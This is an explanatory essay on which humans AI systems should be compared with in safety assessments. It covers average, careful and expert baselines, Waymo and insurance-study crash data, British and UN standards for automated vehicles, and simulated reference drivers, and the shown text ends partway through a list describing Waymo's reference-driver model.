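# Which humans should AI systems be compared with in safety assessments?

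## What it means to compare an AI system with humans

People who build, buy or regulate AI systems often judge them against the humans who do the same work. A carmaker compares an automated vehicle with human drivers, and a hospital compares software that reads scans with radiologists. An AI developer may compare a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text and can answer questions or write code) with chemists or programmers. Society already accepts some human error in each of these jobs, so the human record looks like a ready-made standard. But "safer than a human" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies which human, and under what conditions. Human drivers include teenagers on their first solo trip and chauffeurs with thirty-year clean records, and the same radiologist may read scans differently at ten in the morning and at the end of a night shift.

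A *reference class* is the group of humans, with their tools and working conditions, against which someone judges an AI system. A *human baseline* is the measured performance of a sample from that class. The sample's performance can differ greatly from that of the whole class. For example, a researcher may want to know how a system compares with nurses in general but have results only from forty volunteers at one hospital.

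Choosing a reference class means deciding which people to compare the AI system with, what tools and how much time they have, and what checks apply to their work. People often treat these three decisions as one. "Expert performance" could mean a specialist working alone with a pencil for an hour, or the same specialist with good software, an afternoon and a colleague who reads the result before it goes out. That colleague is a *safety control*, which is any rule, device or second person that prevents, catches or limits an error.

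A few standards of comparison recur in debates about safety. The *average human* represents the mean result of everyone who now does the task, including the impaired, distracted and inexperienced. The *competent and careful human* is a qualified person who is attentive, unimpaired and cautious when the situation calls for it. The *best human* is the top performer in a reference class, or the best of several attempts. A *supervised expert* is a qualified person whose work passes through checks such as a second reader, a crew member or a required approval. Some people want a standard that doesn't refer to humans at all. Of the human standards, only the supervised expert includes checks by definition, and none specifies what tools or how much time the person has.

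### An invented example

Suppose a pharmacy chain is thinking of using an AI system to copy prescriptions into its dispensing records. All the numbers here are invented. The AI makes an error on 10 in every 10,000 prescriptions.

| Human comparator | Error rate | Errors per 10,000 | Does the AI do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average worker | 0.005 | 50 | Yes |
| Trained expert, working alone | 0.003 | 30 | Yes |
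| Best individual | 0.0008 | 8 | No |
| Expert with an independent checker | 0.0003 | 3 | No |

A vendor can truthfully advertise an AI system as five times as accurate as the average worker, even if the system makes more than three times as many errors as an expert with a checker. A critic who cites the second figure doesn't dispute the system's performance, but is comparing it with different humans.

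In the checker's row, an ordinary expert with a colleague makes fewer errors than the most gifted individual in the chain. The arithmetic assumes that the checker misses one error in ten, so that 0.003 × 0.1 = 0.0003. It also assumes that the checker is no more likely to fail on the prescriptions that the expert got wrong; any such dependence would raise the figure. The row compares two people with one machine. If the same checker also caught nine in ten of the AI's errors, the AI with a checker would err on 0.0001 of prescriptions, a lower rate than anyone's in the table. Whether that is the fair comparison depends on whether the chain plans to keep the checker.

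The table has no row for the competent and careful human. If the experts' figure of 0.003 includes tired shifts and interruptions, the same experts would presumably make mistakes less often when rested and attentive. The example doesn't include a figure for the difference, and in real data it is often hard to find one.

### Means, percentiles and best attempts

Even after choosing the people, an assessor can summarize their results as a single number in more than one way. Suppose the average worker's error rate of 0.005 is the mean for a hundred workers with equal workloads, of whom ninety err on 0.002 of prescriptions and ten on 0.032. An AI with an error rate of 0.003 would beat that mean but do worse than ninety of the hundred workers.

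Both statements are useful. The mean is the right figure for judging whether replacing the whole workforce would reduce harm, because the chain can use it to estimate the total number of errors. A percentile shows how many of the chain's workers the AI outperforms, which matters more to a customer whose prescription would otherwise have gone to one of the ninety. It doesn't show how bad the remaining ten are. A best attempt is evidence of what a human can achieve on the task, but it doesn't predict the total number of errors or the typical worker's record.

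The best result in a group also partly reflects luck. If a hundred equally skilled workers, each with a true error rate of 0.001, process 10,000 prescriptions each, they will average ten errors, but the luckiest will most likely make only three or four. Compared with that worker, an AI with the same true error rate would seem far behind the best human. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal for testing AI systems against people across ten mental faculties such as memory and reasoning. Their highest profile is a system at the 99th percentile of the human sample on every faculty. They note that beating the sample's maximum would be a somewhat stronger test, but that it is difficult to put an uncertainty range around a maximum.

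The ARC Prize Foundation had to change a rule for much the same reason. Its benchmark, introduced in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of small games that come without instructions, and it scores an AI system by how many actions the system needs compared with a human. At the launch, The Decoder reported, that human was the second-best of ten first-time players, with the top player left out to filter outliers. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records the switch on April 14 to the median player on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a single unusually efficient run should not define the baseline. The change is sensible, but an AI that plays exactly as before will now usually get a higher score. The new baseline also leaves out people who gave up. *VISTA* (2026), which tests AI systems on several collections of games and visual puzzles, gives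 the official baseline as the upper-median action count among players who completed the level.

A group's achievement can also be mistaken for an individual's. On ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the benchmark, the human score of 100% meant that at least two of the people who tried each task, nine or ten on average, had solved at least part of it. According to the LessWrong post *ARC AGI 2 human baseline surpassed updated*, no single person is known to have scored 100% on the set of tasks used to rank AI systems.

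The statistic used to represent human performance can greatly change the result of a comparison. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) demonstrates this with data from Project Euler, a website that publishes mathematical programming puzzles and records how long after publication each registered user submits the right answer. Holmes and Schmitt used these times to estimate a "50% time horizon" for AI models, meaning the length of task, in human time, at which a model succeeds half the time. For the same puzzles and the same answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the horizon was 2.7 hours when the human standard was the single fastest solver of each puzzle, 4.3 hours when it was the fastest five, and 107 hours when it was the fastest fifty.

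Part of that fortyfold spread is an artefact of the site's clock, which starts at publication. The slower entries therefore include people who first opened the puzzle hours or days later, and Holmes and Schmitt prefer the fastest five for that reason. The horizons also depend on a curve fitted to few long puzzles. On the fastest-five measure, only three or four of the fifty puzzles took people longer than the strongest models' horizons. Still, the choice of human baseline changed how the models compared with each other, as well as the absolute numbers. GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 both had horizons of about 2.7 hours when measured against the fastest solver, but their horizons differed by nearly a factor of three when measured against the fastest fifty.

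### Whom to sample

Burnell and colleagues want to compare AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school degree. They would sample widely to capture the full range of human ability. But they would leave out children and adults with less education, because they also want to know how a system will cope with real situations, which call for knowledge that people usually acquire by adulthood and through schooling. They would then report the percentage of the sample that a system outperforms, separately for each faculty, since a system may be far above the median in one and far below it in another.

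Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, object to single reference points such as "average person" or "expert" altogether. They would grade each test question by the share of the whole world population that could answer it. The level of a question is

L = −log_B(p)

where p is that share and B is the base of the scale. With B = 10, a question that one person in ten can answer sits at level 1, and a question that one in a thousand can answer sits at level 3. An AI system's level on an ability then corresponds to a position in the whole human distribution, and "human level" becomes a range.

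Nobody has put these questions to a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues estimate p. They ask a language model to predict the target population's success rate from the question, the success rate of a group that took the test, and descriptions of both populations. To check the method, they had models predict the results of everyone who took a test from the results of one subgroup. On ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true rates was only about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted success rates correlated with the full TIMSS results at about 0.83. The adjustment therefore seems to have made the estimates worse on TIMSS, the more varied test, and extrapolating from test-takers to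 all of humanity is a much bigger step.

Their results do support the complaint that "levels" on different abilities are hard to compare. Moving up one level cut the estimated share of people who succeed by a factor of about 17 for attention and about 5 for knowledge, but made almost no difference for comprehension.

The two proposals would rank the same system differently, since on any test that rewards schooling it should rank lower among adults who finished secondary school than among everyone alive. For safety, the larger limitation is that both proposals sample people in general, when the relevant average is that of people who do the job. Software that reads scans better than 99% of adults has mostly outperformed people who have never read one. Burnell and colleagues say clearly that their tests are no substitute for trying a system in the work it is intended for.

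Most baselines are much more haphazard than either proposal. Besides the ARC-AGI-3 players, *VISTA* uses three human references: the one novice among two computer science graduate students; the median of those who played, out of 106 people recruited online; and the accuracy of sixteen adults with at least a bachelor's degree. Any of these could appear on a chart as a line labeled "human".

### Tools, time and checks

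In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI models design machine-learning experiments and interpret the results. They recruited 24 experts for eight tasks, with at least two experts per task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the baseline. Experts and models had the same 40 hours on one graphics processor and the same AI assistant to write the code, but the experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached a score comparable to the expert baseline in less than half the computing time (a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37).

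In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), by contrast, the two people who attempted each task had a soft limit of four hours and could use a coding assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The AI agent ran on the same model and trailed the stronger of the two people on most tasks. This shows that a person with the model can do better than the model alone. It doesn't show how the agent would compare with someone who had no AI help, though many readers will assume it does.

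Equal conditions are hard to arrange because a researcher has to decide what to equalise. Jaffe and Sherburn matched computing time but not money. An average run cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, and they suggest that the model might do even better on an equal budget. Their "best expert" score also combines the best human attempts on each task, which may come from different people, while each model's score is an average over repeated runs. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving human participants the same tools the AI system will have. They admit that this can spoil a test, since a memory test taken with internet access measures how well people search.

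A human baseline can include the effects of checks that the study wasn't designed to measure. Project Euler users learn immediately whether an answer is right and can try again without penalty, whereas most of the models that Holmes and Schmitt studied had to give one final answer without that feedback. In *TasteVal*, an automatic monitor rejected badly specified experiments before they used any computing time. It rejected an average of between five and six proposals per human run, and about one proposal for every two runs by Opus 5.5. The humans and the model had the same monitor, but the humans relied on it more, and their baseline might well have been weaker without it.

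Readers can account for choices about the human comparison only if someone reports them. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developers should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had. Developers should also justify any summary of human performance that uses neither the mean nor the measure they use for the model.

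A regulator or developer can permit an AI system's release because it errs less often than the humans chosen for comparison. In tests of dangerous abilities, the comparison can instead lead them to add safeguards, for example if the system matches experts at planning a cyberattack.

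## The case for the average human

If an AI system does less harm on average than the people it replaces, switching to it reduces total harm, even if many of them individually do less harm than it does. The usability researcher Jakob Nielsen, in *Compare AI to Average Humans, Not the Best Human*, argues that the fair comparison for an AI is with whoever would otherwise do the work, usually a person of ordinary ability. He adds that in remote parts of poor countries, there may be no human available.

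For driving, the argument fits in one line:

change in crashes = (A × a) − (M × r)

Here A is the number of miles the AI drives and a is its crash rate. M is the number of human miles it replaces, and r is the crash rate of the people who would have driven them. If the AI drives exactly the miles it replaces (A = M) and replaces a cross-section of drivers, then r is the mean human rate, and crashes fall whenever a is lower than r. The calculation doesn't use the crash rate of the median driver or the best driver. The mean is weighted by distance, so a person who drives 30,000 miles a year counts three times as much as one who drives 10,000.

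Nielsen applies this logic to road deaths. He takes an insurance study in which self-driving cars had 93% fewer bodily-injury claims per mile than human-driven ones, and calculates that with the same reduction in deaths, nearly 40,000 of the 42,939 people who died on American roads in 2021 would have lived. He says he would accept the headline that self-driving cars had killed 3,006 Americans. He also counts delay as a harm, because people keep crashing while everyone waits for a better system. Nielsen admits that a result for injuries may not carry over to deaths. The study's data also come from a handful of cities with little snow, so the 40,000 figure is more an illustration of the argument than a forecast.

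### From police reports to a benchmark

Driving suits this argument because American states record both crashes and miles driven. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, bases its human crash rate on police reports from the counties where it operates. It counts the passenger vehicles that crashed on roads other than freeways and divides by the miles people drove on those roads. It also raises the injury figure to allow for crashes that nobody reported to the police.

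The average human's crash rate should be measured in crashed vehicles, not crashes, because a robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes. In 2022 the United States had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the number of crashes would make the average human look nearly twice as safe.

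The next adjustment is for location. Suppose people crash 6 times per million miles downtown and 2 times in the suburbs, and drive 20% of their miles downtown. Their average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that drives 70% of its miles downtown should instead be compared with 4.8, the rate average drivers would have on the same mix of streets. A fleet with a rate of 3 would be worse than the unadjusted average but better than the adjusted one. Waymo (2025) added a weighting of this kind in March 2025, along with a data file that lets other researchers repeat it.

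Time of day also affects crash rates, but the public mileage figures are annual averages. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues used commercial traffic data instead. They found that human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. were two to six times the overall average, depending on the outcome and the day. People who drove at the same places and times as Waymo's fleet would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the general population. These adjustments make Waymo look better, but they are reasonable because a suburban commuter's crash risk at noon is a poor guide to the risk of driving downtown at 2 a.m.

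### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes with the location-adjusted benchmark, whoever was at fault:

| Outcome | What counts | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | Police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | −85% to −99% |
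| Airbag deployment | An airbag fired in any vehicle in the crash | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | −77% to −85% |
| Any injury | Someone reported an injury, inside or outside the vehicle | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −79% to −85% |

The intervals in the table are calculated from Waymo's crash counts using the Poisson method, which is standard for rare events, and they treat the human benchmark as exact. Waymo plots its own intervals on its charts. The top row has the widest interval because it is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 that the benchmark implies. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven enough miles to compare deaths separately.

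Scanlon and colleagues report intervals for an earlier stage, when Waymo had driven 127 million miles, using the benchmark that matches time as well as place. Waymo's rate was 90% lower for serious or fatal injuries (95% interval 78% to 100%), 86% lower for airbag deployments (80% to 93%) and 82% lower for any injury (77% to 88%). So the result doesn't depend on one way of building the benchmark, though Waymo has an obvious interest in all of these comparisons.

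The percentage reductions are easy to misread when comparing cities, because they depend on the human benchmark as well as Waymo's own crash rate. Waymo's injury-crash rate is about a fifth higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix (0.67 against 0.56 per million miles). Its reduction relative to the human benchmark is still larger in San Francisco (90% against 71%), because the benchmark there is more than three times as high.

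Waymo also uses the rates to estimate how many crashes it prevents. In an update on its safety data, it estimated that it was preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days while driving just over four million miles a week. That estimate assumes that every Waymo mile replaces a mile driven by an average human.

### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from July. It used the crash reports that companies with highly automated vehicles must file with the federal road safety regulator, from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then excluded those that happened off public roads, those with a human driving, those too minor to count as crashes (such as a parking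 gate touching the car) and two with unusable descriptions, leaving 736.

The companies have to report far smaller bumps than most people would. Teoh and colleagues therefore read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the incidents, and counted every "maybe" against the automated vehicles. There is some support for these judgments, because police involvement was recorded in the federal data for 68% of the incidents they marked "yes" and 16% of those marked "no".

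Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million over 222 billion miles, again without freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. For crashes with injuries, it was 81% lower. The overall rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there in half a million miles.

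This is good evidence that Waymo beats the average driver, and it comes from people outside the company, although they had to use Waymo's own mileage figures. It also shows how loosely "average" is defined. Waymo's San Francisco benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is about 1.3. Teoh and colleagues included Oakland and other surrounding places, didn't weight their figure toward the streets where Waymo drives, and didn't add unreported crashes. The two figures also cover different years. Waymo beats both by a wide margin, but a system with 3 injury crashes per million miles would beat only Waymo's benchmark.

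### Drunk drivers and typical drivers

The average driver's record includes the crashes of drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge this, and write that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't by itself make an automated vehicle "safe". Streetsblog NYC headlined an article *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar*. Waymo itself has looked for a higher standard, and *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a benchmark based on a "nominal safe driver".

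Defenders of the average-human benchmark can reply that drunk drivers injure people. A benchmark that left out drunk drivers would also leave out the harm that AI could most easily prevent.

The reply works for the total number of errors, but it is less comforting to anyone who now depends on a good worker. In the invented pharmacy example, ninety workers err on 0.002 of prescriptions, ten err on 0.032, and the AI errs on 0.003. If each worker handles 10,000 prescriptions, replacing all hundred cuts the chain's errors from 5,000 to 3,000. Errors affecting the ten bad workers' customers fall from 3,200 to 300, but those affecting the other ninety's customers rise from 1,800 to 2,700. If the chain replaced only the ten, it would have 2,100 errors in all. Beating the mean therefore shows that replacing everyone would improve on the present arrangement, but not that it is the best way to use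 the AI.

How much this matters depends on the size of the gap between the AI and the average human. An AI that is 10% better than the average driver could easily be worse than most sober ones. On Waymo's figures, a sober and attentive driver would need 82% fewer injury crashes than average to match its cars. Some drivers may be that safe, but this is hard to check because nobody records how many miles people drive sober.

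Adjusting for the hours when Waymo drives probably raises the human benchmark's share of drunk drivers. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Waymo's fleet does about four times as large a share of its driving overnight as the average person does. The head of an association of state road safety offices told the publication that impaired driving is most common late at night and at weekends. Whether the benchmark should include these extra drunk drivers depends on how Waymo's passengers would otherwise have got home.

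### Who loses the trip to a robotaxi

Some of those passengers would have driven, a few of them drunk. Many would have called an Uber, and for them r should be the crash rate of Uber drivers.

In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) made this comparison using early data from San Francisco. Uber's drivers reported 15.5 crashes per million miles over 139 million miles in 2020. Waymo's driverless cars had 14.1, from 14 crashes in just under a million miles. With so few crashes, the difference could easily be chance, and Chen and Shladover drew no conclusion from it. Driverless cars from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had about 59 crashes per million miles in unpaid service and 64 in paid service. The gap between Cruise and Uber's drivers is too wide to be chance alone, though part of it may reflect reporting, since robotaxi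 companies had to report every crash and Uber drivers may not have reported all of theirs. Comparing AI systems with human drivers in this way can reveal a bad system, and Waymo's results don't transfer to other companies.

Ride-hail drivers may not be safer than average. Chen and Shladover point out that these drivers are younger and more often male than drivers in general, and work longer hours, all of which raises their crash risk. Their crash rate is also disputed. Two earlier studies of leased ride-hail cars in San Francisco put it at 36 and 50 crashes per million miles. Cruise combined these results for its own comparison, but Chen and Shladover suspect that its estimate was too high, partly because it may have counted some crashes twice.

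Waymo agrees that a comparison with taxi or ride-hail drivers would be useful, but says no public data support one across a wide range of outcomes. This is partly because Uber and Lyft heavily redacted their later filings to California's regulator. For now, the average driver is partly a stand-in for a more relevant group that nobody outside those companies can measure.

A robotaxi may also replace no driver at all. Streetsblog NYC objects that robotaxis add traffic and that public transport is far safer than any car. It cites a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do. Waymo answers that total driving would have to grow by more than 80% before crashes increased. If anything, that understates its case, because with an injury-crash rate at 18% of the human figure, its cars would have to add more than four miles of new driving for every mile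 they took from an average driver before injury crashes increased. But the calculation doesn't cover passengers who would otherwise have taken the bus. For them, r is the bus's crash rate, and a robotaxi may be less safe than the bus even if it is much safer than the average driver.

### Who bears the remaining risk

If an AI halved total injuries but doubled injuries to cyclists, the replacement argument would still favor it. Many people would object because the AI would make others safer by putting cyclists in more danger. A defender of the average can add a second test, that no group should end up worse off, but this test goes beyond the argument from total harm and requires much more data.

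Waymo's figures by crash type are uneven, though mostly reassuring. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 implied by the benchmark. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, at 88 against 169. These make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers, even though they happen at a lower rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares this mix of crash types across all the companies that report to the regulator. This comparison can identify the types that have fallen least, but without mileage data it can't show whether any type has become more frequent.

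Teoh and colleagues found a rate of crashes with cyclists 1.19 times that of human drivers. That estimate is based on three crashes, and its interval of 0.38 to 3.69 is compatible with anything from a large reduction to a large increase. Waymo's newer data cover more than five times the mileage and show 9 crashes with injured cyclists, compared with an expected 65. The results for pedestrians and motorcyclists are similarly good. None of these categories separates children from adults, so a problem specific to children could go unnoticed.

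Injuries also fell partly because some of the cars were empty. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the institute's study, 31 involved a car with nobody in it, and these caused injuries less often than the rest. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes that set off an airbag have fallen by about as much as injuries. This is a strong reply, because empty cars can't explain a fall in airbag deployments.

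Crash rates leave out other harms. Streetsblog lists robotaxis that parked in bike lanes, passed school buses and blocked emergency vehicles. Crash counts can also miss what a robotaxi does after an impact. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) describes an October 2023 crash in San Francisco in which a human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed beneath a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi then drove 20 feet to the curb with her pinned underneath, whereas a human driver would probably have stopped.

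## The case for the competent and careful human

British law expects people to drive competently and carefully, whatever the average driver does, so someone who knocks down a cyclist while texting can't plead that many other drivers text too. In *Self-driving vehicles* (2022), the Department for Transport proposed holding automated vehicles to the same standard, and pointed out that a competent and careful driver is safer than the average one.

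Competence covers a driver's skills, such as controlling the vehicle and spotting hazards. Care concerns how the driver uses them, for example by slowing down near a school before anything has gone wrong.

The drawback is that there is no crash rate for competent and careful drivers, because mileage figures don't separate careful driving from the rest. A regulator who chooses this standard therefore has to describe or simulate such a driver, and the standard's quality depends on how accurately they do so.

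### Britain's choice

In *Automated Vehicles* (2022), the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission considered three safety standards for an automated vehicle: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who doesn't cause a fault accident (a crash for which that driver is to blame), or safer overall than the average driver. Suppose average drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles and competent, careful drivers have 2. A vehicle with 3 would meet the third standard but not the first. A vehicle that brakes abruptly for no good reason might meet the second standard if the drivers who hit it from behind are legally to blame.

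Everyone who answered the Commissions' consultation wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general. They disagreed about how much safer, and some thought all three standards were too low. The Commissions recommended that ministers choose a standard and publish it. When the government proposed the competent and careful driver as the standard later that year, 56% of respondents were in favor and 39% were against. Some wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one or that it would reduce collisions. Many asked what "competent and careful" meant.

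The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorized vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Britain's roads should be safer with them than without them. In the invented example, the vehicle with 3 injury crashes per million miles could meet the second aim by replacing average drivers, but it would not meet the first.

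The Department for Transport published the draft statement on June 17, 2026, in *Automated vehicles* (2026), a public consultation. The Act allows a standard higher than the careful and competent driver, and some people had asked for one, but the department chose a standard "equivalent" to that driver. It argued that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard. Many of the behaviors suggested for it were already part of careful and competent driving. The department also expected stricter requirements than the United Nations rules to delay deployment.

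Members of the public gave the standard moderate support in six workshops that Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues held for the department. They accepted it more readily once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's standard of driving, but they often found its wording ambiguous.

### The United Nations rules

The UN's forum for vehicle regulation adopted a similar standard at its session of June 22–26, 2026. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as UN Regulation 185. The draft, which the Department for Transport had quoted a few days earlier, requires "as a general concept" that a system's safety be "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". The final changes that GlobalAutoRegs describes concern numbering, punctuation, fallback requirements and data recording, so this sentence probably did not change.

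UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, summarized the requirement as matching or exceeding "a competent human driver". This omits "careful", the harder part of the standard. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, whereas the Department for Transport had expected early 2027.

The phrase "as a general concept" leaves room for interpretation. In May 2026 Britain proposed new explanatory text for the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) of UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum. Under this text, each manufacturer should explain how it determines and applies the concept, and may use either a reference driver (a model of a human) or a list of behaviors to do so. A later amendment at UNECE adds that manufacturers may combine approaches and that nobody should presume one is better than another. Two companies could therefore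 both claim to match the competent and careful human while comparing their vehicles with quite different imagined drivers.

### A list of behaviors

Britain's draft has ten principles for how vehicles should behave. Vehicles should obey traffic law, keep control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather and behave predictably, among other things. They should also avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users, a principle that addresses a gap in the argument from total harm. Under another principle, human data used for comparison should come from comparable places and represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding.

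The Department for Transport considered but rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Britain has no large fleet of self-driving vehicles, so a trial would produce too few crashes for a reliable comparison. Some police forces have also had trouble recording collisions. Crash figures arrive too late to help an official decide whether to let a vehicle onto the road, but an examiner can watch how the vehicle behaves before that decision is made.

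Britain's driving-test and vehicle approval agencies have worked together to adapt the framework that driving examiners use. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific comparator for lane-keeping systems, a driver good enough to enter the training program for driving examiners. These are real people, so the authority could ask them to drive the same roads. Their standard is also far above that of an ordinary license holder.

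The department assumes, plausibly, that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers. A driving test can be short because an examiner who sees a person handle one junction well can reasonably expect them to handle the next. But software may fail at a junction that looks no harder to a human examiner, and the department itself warns that automated vehicles may introduce different risks.

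*Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) argues that simulation tests focus too much on avoiding collisions. It proposes judging a vehicle's behavior both in single scenarios and across many, before and after the vehicle goes into service.

Care is harder to grade than competence. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), researchers tested Autoware Universe, an open-source driving program, in 108 runs in which another vehicle cut in front of it. It had no collisions, so it passed the test of competence. The researchers then graded its caution on a five-step scale from "aggressive" to "ultra-conservative". When they used time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to meet if neither changed speed, 98 of the 108 runs were ultra-conservative.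 When they used the smallest gap between the vehicles, only 20 were, and 18 fell in the two most aggressive grades. An official who asked for "careful" driving would have to specify which measure to use.

### The simulated driver in UN Regulation 157

An older UN rule, Regulation 157, already includes a reference driver. It took effect in January 2021 and covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. A system shouldn't have a collision that a competent and careful driver could have prevented, so the regulation offers two computer models to help identify which collisions are preventable. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes how each model responds when a vehicle cuts in from the next lane.

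The first, a Japanese model with fixed reaction times, starts timing the driver's reaction when the other vehicle strays more than 0.375 meters from the center of its own lane. The simulated driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. It brakes only if the time to collision is under 2 seconds. Its braking then builds over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 meters per second squared, a hard emergency stop.

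Suppose a car is closing on a slower vehicle at 10 meters per second (22 mph) when that vehicle starts to move into its lane. The gap shrinks by 11.5 meters in the first 1.15 seconds, then by another 9.5 meters before braking brings the two to the same speed. If the initial gap is 25 meters, the simulated driver avoids a crash, so an automated system should too. If it is 20 meters, the simulated driver crashes, and the collision counts as unpreventable.

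Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 real near-crashes. These came from an American study in which more than 3,000 volunteers drove for up to two years with cameras and radar in their cars. In each case the driver had braked to avoid a vehicle that cut in. The researchers removed the driver's reaction, kept the other vehicle on its original path, and let each model take over. With no reaction, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

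The fixed-delay model crashed in three of the events. It reacted in 34, and in 27 of those it braked later than the real driver. The median difference over the 34 was half a second. People respond faster when a threat is more urgent, but this model can't, and in all three crashes the other vehicle was moving sideways quickly.

The regulation's second model predicts where both vehicles will go and then brakes in proportion to the danger. It had no crashes, but it braked earlier than the real driver in 28 of the 38 events. Across all 38, it braked a median of 0.7 seconds earlier. In one event it braked for a vehicle two lanes away.

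The drivers in this study had an advantage, because a near-crash is by definition a crash that the driver avoided. The advantage was probably small, since only three of the 685 cut-ins the sample was drawn from were crashes. Two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the group was closer to average, or even below average, than to competent and careful. Thirty-eight events of one type can't establish how the models perform in general, but they do show that a system could match the fixed-delay model and still crash where ordinary drivers wouldn't. The second model has the opposite fault, because it may treat a crash as preventable when even a careful person would have had no reason to brake in time.

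### Waymo's simulated drivers

In 2022, Waymo introduced its own reference driver, which the company's *Benchmarking AV Safety* calls NIEON, for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. The driver's reaction time is measured from the moment another road user violates its expectations, and it is shorter when the surprise is sudden than when it develops gradually.

Waymo simulated how its own software and NIEON would have responded in fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. NIEON avoided 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's software avoided 75%. NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, compared with 93% for the software. Both crash percentages could come from as few as eight crashes, in which case the software would have avoided one more crash than NIEON.

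Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, explain how Waymo uses NIEON as a pass mark. The software must do about as well as NIEON or better within each group of similar scenarios and each type of road user, so that good results with cars can't offset bad ones with pedestrians. It doesn't have to outperform NIEON in every scenario. One reason is that the simulation tries braking, swerving left and swerving right for NIEON and keeps whichever turns out best, whereas a real driver must choose without knowing the outcome. They also point out that no human matches NIEON, since everyone looks away from the road sometimes.

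In June 2026 Waymo announced a more elaborate model, the Reference Driver or ReD, which it describes as a careful and competent human. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, set out the research behind it, a collaboration between Waymo and Delft University of Technology. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which people act so as to minimize surprise. The simulated driver repeats four steps:

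1. It estimates the other vehicle's position and speed from how large the vehicle looks and how fast that size is growing. It can't detect very slow growth, so it may miss a distant car's braking at first.
2. It imagines several things the other vehicle might do next. It favors those that follow traffic rules, until the vehicle starts breaking them.
3. It adds up evidence that its present plan will turn out badly. It makes a completely new plan only when that evidence reaches a threshold.
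4. It compares a limited number of plans and picks the one with the best score. Collisions, harsh braking, leaving the lane, losing speed and thin safety margins all count against a plan.

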